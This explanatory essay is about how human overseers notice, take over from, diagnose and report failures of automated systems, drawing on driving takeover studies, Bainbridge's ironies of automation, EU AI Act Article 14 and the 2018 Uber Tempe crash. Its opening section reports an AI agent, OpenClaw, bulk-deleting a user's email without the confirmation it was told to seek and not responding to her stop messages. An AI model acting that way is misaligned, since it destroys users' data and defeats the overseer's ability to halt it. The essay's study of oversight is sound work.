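# Human overseers of automated systems: diagnosing incidents or taking emergency control

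## What a human overseer can do when an automated system fails

Human oversight means having people watch an automated system and act on what it does, so that its failures do less harm. An overseer is anyone assigned to do this. Examples include test drivers in self-driving cars, pilots using autopilots, and staff at AI companies who monitor AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision). Overseers take control when something goes wrong. They also find out what went wrong and tell the people who can keep it from happening again. People disagree about whether taking control or diagnosing and reporting failures adds more safety.

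In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab according to Krebs on Security (2026), set an AI agent called OpenClaw to work on her email inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting mail in bulk without asking. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to her Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to halt it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

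A person nearby could do six things about this. The first was to notice that mail was disappearing. The second was takeover, which means stopping, overriding or replacing the system's action while the event is still under way. The third was to record the event. Yue kept screenshots, which Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reproduced on a weblog. The fourth was to explain it. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* recounts that the agent had done well on a smaller "toy" inbox, and that Yue believed the volume of the real one had set off compaction, a step in which an agent condenses the earlier part of its session to save space and can lose instructions. The fifth was to report the failure, which Yue did by posting about it in public. The sixth was to make sure somebody fixed it.

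Release 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw widened the set of phrases that halt the agent, so a user can now stop it by sending "please stop" or "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as a message by itself (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes give no reason for the change. It should make the next takeover easier, but if Yue was right that compaction caused the failure, a longer list of stop phrases doesn't fix that cause.

The six functions differ in what they start from, what they produce and how long a person has.

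| Function | Starts from | Produces | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The system's behaviour, its logs, an alert | A judgement that something is wrong | Early enough to leave time for the next step |
| Take over | That judgement, and a control that works | A changed course of events | Seconds in a moving car, longer with slower systems |
| Record | The event as it runs, or its traces | Evidence that other people can examine | Before logs disappear and memories fade |
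| Explain | The record | A cause, known well enough to say what would prevent a repeat | Days to months |
| Report | The record, with or without an explanation | Knowledge in the hands of people who can act on it | Before the next event of the same kind |
| See the fix made | The explanation and the report | A changed system, tested against the old failure | Before the same conditions return |

Takeover has a stricter deadline than diagnosis. The overseer has only the time between the first sign of a hazard and the last moment when action can still prevent harm. Noticing the hazard uses up part of that time, and people often run out of it. Diagnosis, or explaining what failed and why, can wait until the event is over, and usually should. Yue did not need to know anything about compaction to shut the agent down. One of her messages in the screenshots was a diagnostic question, asking the agent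 to describe what it was doing, when only stopping it would have saved any mail.

### Harm averted now and harm averted later

Taking control during an incident can at most prevent the harm that has not happened yet, which for Yue meant losing the emails still in her inbox. Recording, explaining and reporting the failure did nothing to recover the messages already gone. Any benefit from these steps would come in later events of the same kind, whether they affected other people's inboxes or hers again. That benefit grows with the number of such events and the share of them that the fix prevents, and it is zero if nobody makes the fix.

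*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division. Real-time oversight halts or corrects a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight looks at behaviour over days or weeks and changes the system, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. The framework also includes a compliance layer, which serves both benefits rather than adding a third. In this layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by ordering that a hospital's AI model be retrained.

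Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who sees that the tool has missed a bleed corrects the report, which makes that patient safer. If the radiologist does nothing else, the tool will make the same mistake on the next similar scan. If the radiologist also passes the pattern on, a clinical safety officer can check whether it recurs, and the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and notify the vendor. One person can hold both roles, but correcting the report and passing on the pattern are still separate tasks, and a busy department can easily do the first without the second.

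### Control and oversight as separate things

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think that regulators have blurred the two kinds of work by using "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. They borrow a distinction from research on company boards, where control includes the capacity to start, constrain or end an action and oversight means watching what others do. Applied to AI, control happens beforehand or in real time and aims to prevent failure. It belongs to engineering and daily operations, and includes programmed limits, sandboxes, a person who must approve a step, and a shutdown procedure. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and works through detection, repair and incentives. They call the two together "supervision", while most other writers on the subject, including Gaube and colleagues, call both "oversight".

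Yue tried to exercise control in this sense twice, first by instructing the system in advance to confirm before acting and then by sending it messages from her phone in real time, but both attempts failed. The screenshots and the explanation were forms of oversight.

In red-teaming, people or models try to make a system fail so that developers can study and fix the failure. Manheim and Homewood classify red-teaming before release as preventive, active oversight. They deliberately do not count it as control, although the research programme known as AI control includes it. Anomaly detection, in which software alerts a person when something looks unusual, is preventive but passive, because nobody has to watch continuously. Reports of accidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) count as oversight after the fact.

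Manheim and Homewood's most useful point is that "preventative oversight ultimately requires control." A red team's finding prevents harm only if a developer then changes the system or restricts its use, and an alert does so only if the person who receives it can intervene. A summary table in their paper lists anomaly detection among after-the-event reviews, next to logging and postmortems, which contradicts the main text. The slip is understandable because the same detector is a preventive tool if someone can act on the alert while the event is running, and a source of evidence if nobody can. Manheim and Homewood concede that some of these labels depend on where managers draw the boundary of a system. For example, a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line can be seen as part of a controlled process or as an outside overseer of it.

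Oversight that comes too late to prevent a failure can still give managers a reason to reduce risk in advance, help keep the same failure from recurring, and warn other firms. All of this depends on detecting the failure, and firms have incentives not to look very hard. One rough measure of how well supervision works is coverage multiplied by detection multiplied by remediation. Suppose overseers watch 80 per cent of what a system does, catch 80 per cent of the failures there and fix 80 per cent of what they catch. If failures are spread evenly across the system's activity, overseers fix only about half of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Because the rates are multiplied, strong performance at one step does little to make up for weak performance at another.

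Manheim and Homewood consider after-the-event oversight insufficient for preventing loss of control of AI systems, especially where an accident could kill people or cause a larger disaster. They also think real-time human control is not always possible. Some systems act faster than a person can, and others, such as a language model changing a large body of code, do things whose effects even the developers may not understand at the time.

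### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derives four conditions for a person to oversee a system well. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with a stop button that does not work. Yue's phone was a case of the latter.
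- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. A person watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles may lose this through sheer boredom. Someone who slams a stop button by reflex still has it.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting interest that gets in the way.

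On their account, the first three amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a related experiment, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how people feel in the role, but it does not show how well they perform.

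Sterz and colleagues had intervention in mind, and their definition of oversight excludes tasks such as monitoring system performance or making engineering decisions. But they say the conditions also fit many other roles in the development and use of AI. Across the six functions, a person can meet some of the conditions without meeting others.

Taking over requires knowledge, sustained attention, causal power and the right intentions all at once, in the time available. An overseer who understands the hazard but has no working control will fail, as will one who has a working control but isn't paying attention. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to both knowledge and causal power. Noticing a failure requires knowledge and sustained attention but no power over the system. Diagnosis requires far more knowledge than takeover does, including logs and often the ability to rerun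 the system, but the investigator needs no power over the original event and can wait until rested. Reporting depends most on intentions, because a report may embarrass the person who writes it or their employer. It also requires indirect causal power, since someone else has to act on the report. Sterz and colleagues accept this kind of power in low-urgency settings. For an AI tool that ranks university applicants, they think it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and forward the problem to the provider. Ensuring that the system is fixed requires power over its design, which the developer usually has and the overseer does not.

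The functions can also interfere with each other. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who know they must file a report every time they override a system may hold back when they doubt they could justify it. A rule meant to improve diagnosis would then prevent some takeovers.

Intentions depend on the job as well as on the person. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. In the first session of each workshop, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found it ineffective and frustrating. These were short exercises with willing experts, so they are weak evidence about motivation over months. Still, a person who did that job every day might well stop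 trying.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law provides for both diagnosis and emergency control, though not equally. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes remote biometric identification. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated in July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and monitor it with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that halts it in a safe state. The paragraph also covers interpreting the output correctly and staying aware of automation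 bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

The article covers both noticing and takeover. The word "addressing" at most implies full diagnosis, which means finding a cause and preventing a repeat. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg says that the Act's concept of human oversight covers only activity during use by someone able to intervene, and that this is a small part of what people do to keep AI systems in check. The Act deals with serious-incident reports in a separate chapter. Of the four conditions, Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control reflected in the article, but little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions.

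None of this is legally binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

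## Taking over in an emergency: how much time it needs and why people are late

A stop button like the one Article 14 requires helps only if the overseer presses it in time. Most of the evidence on how long people take to intervene comes from cars, because researchers can put a driver in a simulator, stage a hazard and time the response. The response times are specific to driving, but the steps between a hazard and a response are much the same in a cockpit or a control room.

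### Five steps from the hazard to the brakes

Suppose an automated car is heading for a stopped lorry that its software has failed to recognise. Before the car slows down, a cue has to appear, the driver has to see or hear it, understand it and choose an action, and the action has to take effect.

The cue may come late because fog or a bend hides the lorry. Automation can also hide a cue, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. A controller that keeps correcting for a fault holds the readings near normal, so operators may not see a trend until it is beyond control.

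Drivers who are looking elsewhere can miss a purely visual alert. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to an alert they could hear or feel than to one they could only see. Drivers whose eyes had been closed beforehand took about 1.2 seconds longer to respond. Both figures come from only a few experiments.

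Understanding the scene can take much longer than seeing the cue. For the doctoral thesis *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu (2020) showed 34 people video clips of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to rebuild the scene by placing cars on a screen. They judged the number of cars around them more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. In a second experiment, 32 people also had to choose whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or leave the car alone. After watching a hazardous scene for 9 seconds, they chose correctly only 75 per cent of the time.

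The driver then has to carry out the action. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, holding a phone or tablet added 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.3 seconds for a visual task that left the hands free. After that, the car needs distance to brake. In other systems, the control itself may fail at this point, as Yue's messages to OpenClaw did.

These steps can overlap. Drivers can grab the wheel before they understand the traffic around them, so a quick takeover isn't always a good one. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

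### The time budget at 45 mph

A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels while the driver responds plus the distance it travels while braking. If *v* is the speed, *t* the response time and *a* the deceleration, the total is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 45 mph the car travels 20.1 metres a second, so it covers 50 metres during a 2.5-second response and another 29 metres while braking hard at 7 m/s². To stop in time, the driver must begin to respond about 79 metres before the point of impact, which is 3.9 seconds away at that speed.

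The time the driver has to act, called the time budget, runs out 29 metres from the lorry, when the brakes must already be on. A driver who first sees the lorry at 79 metres has a budget of 2.5 seconds, and a 2.5-second response uses all of it. (Studies of driving usually count the budget up to the collision itself, so their figures look more generous than this one.)

A small delay can make a crash much faster, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. If the driver in this example takes 3 seconds instead of 2.5, the car hits the lorry at about 27 mph. At 3.5 seconds it hits at about 38 mph, and at 4 seconds it reaches the lorry before the brakes come on.

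Drivers need to see farther ahead at higher speeds. At 65 mph the same driver needs 133 metres instead of 79, although the time needed rises only from 3.9 seconds to 4.6. Swerving may take less distance than braking, but the driver has to know whether the next lane is empty, and Lu's participants needed several seconds to gain that kind of awareness.

### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 average takeover times, drawn from 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, close to the figure in the example, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They varied partly because experimenters gave people different amounts of time. Drivers who had a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency.

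Takeover time varies with the situation, so researchers can't measure it once and apply the result everywhere. Drivers with time to spare often use it to check mirrors or adjust their seat, which is sensible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should focus less on getting drivers to respond faster and more on giving them enough time, for instance with sensors that detect hazards from further away.

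In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds in real cars, using 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They treat the difference between these times and simulator results as a warning against applying simulator results directly to the road. One likely reason for the difference is that people in a manufacturer's test car are there to watch the road, while many simulator studies give the driver something else to do.

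The table applies these averages to the 45 mph example.

| Response time | Where the figure comes from | Distance needed to stop | Time before impact when the first sign must come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | Manufacturers' records (Liang and colleagues) | 52 m | 2.6 s |
| 2.5 s | The worked example | 79 m | 3.9 s |
| 2.72 s | Mean of the pooled studies (Zhang and colleagues) | 84 m | 4.2 s |
| 3.61 s | Mean for drivers holding a device (Zhang and colleagues) | 102 m | 5.0 s |

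The times in all four rows are too short to use as design targets. They are averages, but some drivers take far longer, and the driver who crashes is usually one of the slow ones. Timing in these studies also generally stops when the driver first brakes or steers, not when the brakes reach full force.

The pooled means are shorter still because they leave out participants who never responded, and because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through more than one condition. Drivers respond about a second faster the second time they take over, but a driver on the road may be facing an emergency takeover for the first time in years.

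Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot show what time budget would be safe. According to one earlier review they cite, anything under 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver; according to another, 10 seconds is adequate. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues report in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that, in a recent road study, drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary driving. A driver can brake well before that, but with a poorer understanding of the situation.

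Liang and colleagues think the takeover buffer, the time left over after the driver has responded, should be positive but small. If a request comes long before anything seems wrong, a driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Takeovers that nobody requests

In a car with Level 3 automation, the driver may read or watch a film until the car asks them to take over. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in without waiting to be asked.

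Requested takeovers have been studied far more than unrequested ones. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from situations with no request. In experiments that compared the two, drivers took over about 0.6 seconds faster when they received a request. That comparison leaves out the worst outcome of having no request, because a driver who never notices the hazard has no takeover time to average.

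A car can alert the driver to take over only when it detects that it has reached a limit. In the lorry example, the software doesn't recognise the lorry, so no alarm sounds and safety depends on the driver already watching the road. Federal investigators blamed the 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the operator being visually distracted by a phone (Fortune, 2022).

Telling people to pay attention only helps for a while. People watching for rare signals detect a smaller share of them as time passes, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether this also happens to people in automated cars. Twenty-two young adults spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. They had to watch vehicles stopped at intersections and press a button on the steering wheel when one was in a dangerous position.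 The car's automation could not detect the dangerous ones.

In one study, drivers monitoring an automated vehicle detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the start, and they reacted more slowly. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, adds that they found the monitoring difficult and stressful. Findings on the workload of partly automated driving are mixed, though. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found about the same workload as in manual driving.

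The same researchers ran a similar test with 60 drivers, and accuracy fell by 7 to 21 per cent over 40 minutes (Rice University, 2019). Even in the first ten minutes, the best success rate was about 88 per cent. Greenlee told the radio station KTTZ that the drop had ranged from 10 to 40 per cent across this research, depending on how hard the task was. If someone catches 85 per cent of hazards at first and that rate falls by 30 per cent, they end up catching about 60 per cent.

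These studies used simulators, where nobody could get hurt, and that may have made people less careful. But pressing a button is easier than taking over a car, and an experimenter who wants to measure a detection rate within 40 minutes has to stage many hazards, whereas a real overseer may wait weeks for one. I expect real monitoring to go worse than it did in these studies, at least for a person watching alone.

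Professional drivers may do better. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight experienced driving assessors in a seemingly automated car in real Dutch traffic jams, for a little over an hour on average. The assessors received 88 requests to take over and also took over 43 times without being asked. They kept watching the road even though Level 3 automation would have let them stop. But they sat in the back seat, and their controls only signalled a takeover while a hidden driver drove the car. Unlike most overseers, they also had an experimenter beside them who kept asking them to think aloud.

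### More reliable systems and less alert drivers

How often a system fails affects how closely people watch it. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, a 2020 simulator experiment on automatic emergency braking, 48 participants drove through a suburb, each with a braking system that missed threats, worked perfectly, or gave false alarms. All then faced a potentially fatal failure. The drivers whose systems were less sensitive to threats had stayed more vigilant and handled the failure better. Drivers did significantly worse when the car had more autonomy, whichever type of braking system they had.

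This doesn't mean a manufacturer should sell worse brakes, because a system that misses more threats also creates more emergencies. The experiment measured how drivers coped with a failure, not how many crashes would happen overall. Bainbridge had considered a related remedy, artificially raising the failure rate to keep people alert, and rejected it because operators would stop trusting the system.

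The result does fit the larger argument of *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people to do the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch for faults and take over when something unusual happens, and both jobs are harder than they look.

Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the process swing back and forth. After a long time only monitoring the process, a formerly skilled operator may control it like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

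Second, operators lose track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

The third difficulty is monitoring itself, which Bainbridge described as a "very boring but very responsible" job. Citing early experiments on vigilance, she said that even highly motivated people can watch a source effectively for only about half an hour if little happens there. Keeping a log doesn't help much, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check every decision in real time when the computer works faster and weighs more factors than they can.

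Bainbridge therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Eighteen later experiments comparing lower and higher levels of automation support a good part of this. While the automation worked, people generally did better with more of it. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.51 across the 16 experiments that measured routine performance. When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, they tended to do worse the more automation they had been using, with a correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. People also tended to understand the situation less well as automation increased.

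The damage seems greatest when a system goes from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that spanned that boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The exact size means little, because there were so few experiments and the analysis was done after the fact. But the direction is plausible, because people who still choose the action themselves have to keep following what is happening.

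I don't think these experiments settle whether operators' skills fade. In all but four of them the participants were students, and only three used experts. A student who has just learned a task for an experiment may lose track of it when the computer takes over, but has no long-practised skill that could fade. The evidence supports Bainbridge's claims about attention and awareness better than her claim that expertise slowly decays. Results also vary from study to study, and some experiments found no harm from more automation.

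### When takeover works

People do sometimes take over promptly. For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 people driving a Tesla on Autopilot on public roads in Warwickshire, England. At one point the car sounded an alarm and flashed a warning about a vehicle stopped ahead. The driver quickly overrode Autopilot, helped by having the road in view and hands on the wheel. The takeover succeeded, but the alarm was false. The other vehicle was waiting in a turning lane and would not have worried someone driving manually. The driver left Autopilot off for the rest of the trip.

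Another driver in the same study did much worse with a poorer alert. After the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 60 seconds, a dashboard message told the driver to hold the wheel. The driver missed the message for 15 seconds, seemed confused when a tone sounded, and took hold only after a safety driver in the passenger seat explained what to do. By then the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 77 seconds. Banks and colleagues recorded such messages for 11 of the 12 drivers.

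An alarm should therefore be hard to miss and easy to interpret. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) report three experiments with prototype cars on test tracks. The most effective ways of handing over control included a non-visual signal. Bainbridge also wanted alarms, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators, and asked who would notice if the alarm system itself broke.

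An early warning can also give the driver time to understand the scene. Lu tested this with 41 people in a simulator. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, the car asked the driver to watch the road. If pedestrians stepped out, it asked the driver to take over, 5 seconds before it would have hit them. With both messages, drivers looked up when asked and handled the takeover better than with the second message alone. They also reported less workload and more trust. This works for places that a map can mark as risky in advance, such as crossings, but doesn't help with a hazard that neither the map nor the sensors pick up.

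Practice helps with the later steps. Drivers respond about a second sooner the second time they take over, and those who have rehearsed a takeover don't need to work out which control to use. For fairly quick failures, Bainbridge thought operators could "buy time" with responses they had practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator. Operators can't rehearse a specific response to faults that nobody has foreseen, so for those Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies and letting people practise solving problems with the information they have.

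Stopping is the simplest action to practise. It needs no diagnosis, which removes much of the delay in understanding the scene and choosing what to do. Halting an AI run may be this simple when a pause causes little loss. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause another crash. Where shutting down is simple and causes little loss, Bainbridge would have the machine do it automatically, without waiting for a person.

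How fast the failure develops matters most. According to Bainbridge, people can manage a shutdown by hand if the process can safely keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If it fails within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process at all.

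## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: one operator given two jobs

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had the software's log of the drive, video of the operator, and a record of every tap on the tablet she used for notes. These records show why the takeover failed and how much people could learn from it afterwards.

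### From two people in the car to one

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, at first put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and stood ready to take over. The other, the "event tagger", sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted unusual events, such as unexpected behaviour by the software. The tagger also called out road signs, helped to navigate and kept in touch with the base, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, which calls the two positions "pilot" and "co-pilot".

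In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs. It replaced the laptop with a tablet, which let the operator make a note, or event tag, with one or two taps. Uber told the NTSB that combining the jobs let it run more test cars, and that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both. According to FreightWaves' *Should Uber get out of Waymo’s way*, the company said it had reduced only data-gathering, not safety.

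The NTSB disagreed. A second person can also spot hazards, and having a colleague in the next seat reminds the driver to do the job. Merging the two jobs also gave the driver a reason to look away from the road now and then.

The remaining operator now had four of an overseer's six functions: noticing, taking over, recording and reporting. She had to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and tag unusual events as soon as it was safe. Whenever she took over, two icons appeared on the tablet for 10 seconds, and she was supposed to press one if she could. "Critical" was for potentially hazardous situations, and "Autonomy" was for all other takeovers, usually ones where the software had behaved oddly. She was also supposed to report the takeover to a supervisor once she had pulled over or finished the route.

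The operator in the Tempe crash had started her training as an event tagger. She switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
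| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle; again predicts that she will stay still, then that she will travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
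| 0.2 | Ends the suppression, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |
| 0 | | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not predict her path, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been and predicted a path from the new classification alone. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an "other" object was stationary.

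Uber had also not designed the software to expect jaywalkers. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only by observing the person's speed while continuously classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very sudden increase in braking. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the hazard remained and the permitted braking could prevent a collision, the car braked. If that braking could not prevent one, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually,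 instead of braking hard to make the crash less severe.

So Uber relied on the operator in the most urgent situations, but its software did not alert her when suppression began. For the first second of an emergency, she could intervene only if she had seen the hazard herself. An Uber spokesperson told Phoenix New Times that the operator was there to monitor closely and intervene when needed, and that this "absolutely includes the emergency system".

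An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably not have saved Herzberg either. Even the 1.14-second average response in the car manufacturers' records would have left almost no time to brake. By then only automatic braking could have made much difference. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests the car would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph instead of 39 if it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, with the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed.

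### How much time an attentive operator had

According to the NTSB, the operator had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her. But the car was still finishing a bend, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from where it hit her. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

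These figures look conservative. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a car braking to a halt covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at its original speed. The stopping-distance formula, using the braking the police measured on that road, gives the operator about 2.6 seconds to respond from the start of the straight. The average response time in the manufacturers' records is well under that, while the 2.72-second average from the pooled studies is slightly over. She also didn't need to stop completely, because slowing down would have given Herzberg more time to get clear.

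Most of those averages come from drivers whose car prompted them to take over, but this operator got no prompt. The police visibility test was also easier than her task. An officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away, but that officer knew to look for someone. Visual Expert, a website on human vision and accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted its own analysis of how badly people supervise automation when it concluded that the operator caused the crash. The timing evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that someone watching the road would have had a good chance of preventing the collision, but might still have failed.

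### A television programme, not an event tag

The NTSB analysed video of the operator's face and found that she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the previous lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

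She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show that she had last touched it about 19 minutes earlier. Records from a video-streaming service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive.

The operator was looking at a phone, not tagging, so the crash does not show that tagging distracts drivers, though the NTSB had reason to worry about a driver who must look away to tap a screen. Merging the two jobs could still have contributed to the crash, because a colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg or told the operator to put the phone away. This is an inference that cannot be tested.

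She last used the tablet after a takeover that went well. The software sounded an alert because it was handing back control, and she took the wheel three seconds later. She tagged the event and switched the automation back on 10 seconds after taking over. The television show was already streaming, although the records don't establish whether she was looking at it. She did both jobs promptly after that alert, but on Mill Avenue the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

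### The probable cause and Uber's part in it

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of its operators, and no adequate way to address automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. It attributed all three to Uber's poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

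Uber could have caught the operator's behaviour before the crash, because each car had a camera facing the driver. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Through these checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining the other nine. The operator in the Tempe crash had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of that operator.

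Nobody at the Advanced Technologies Group worked solely on assessing the risks of road testing. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did it as an extra duty. Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

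### What the investigation and Uber's reviews produced

Investigators could still find out why the software had failed after it was too late for the operator to help Herzberg. They relied mostly on machine records, using sensor data to trace the software's changing classifications and the tablet's log to correct the operator's account.

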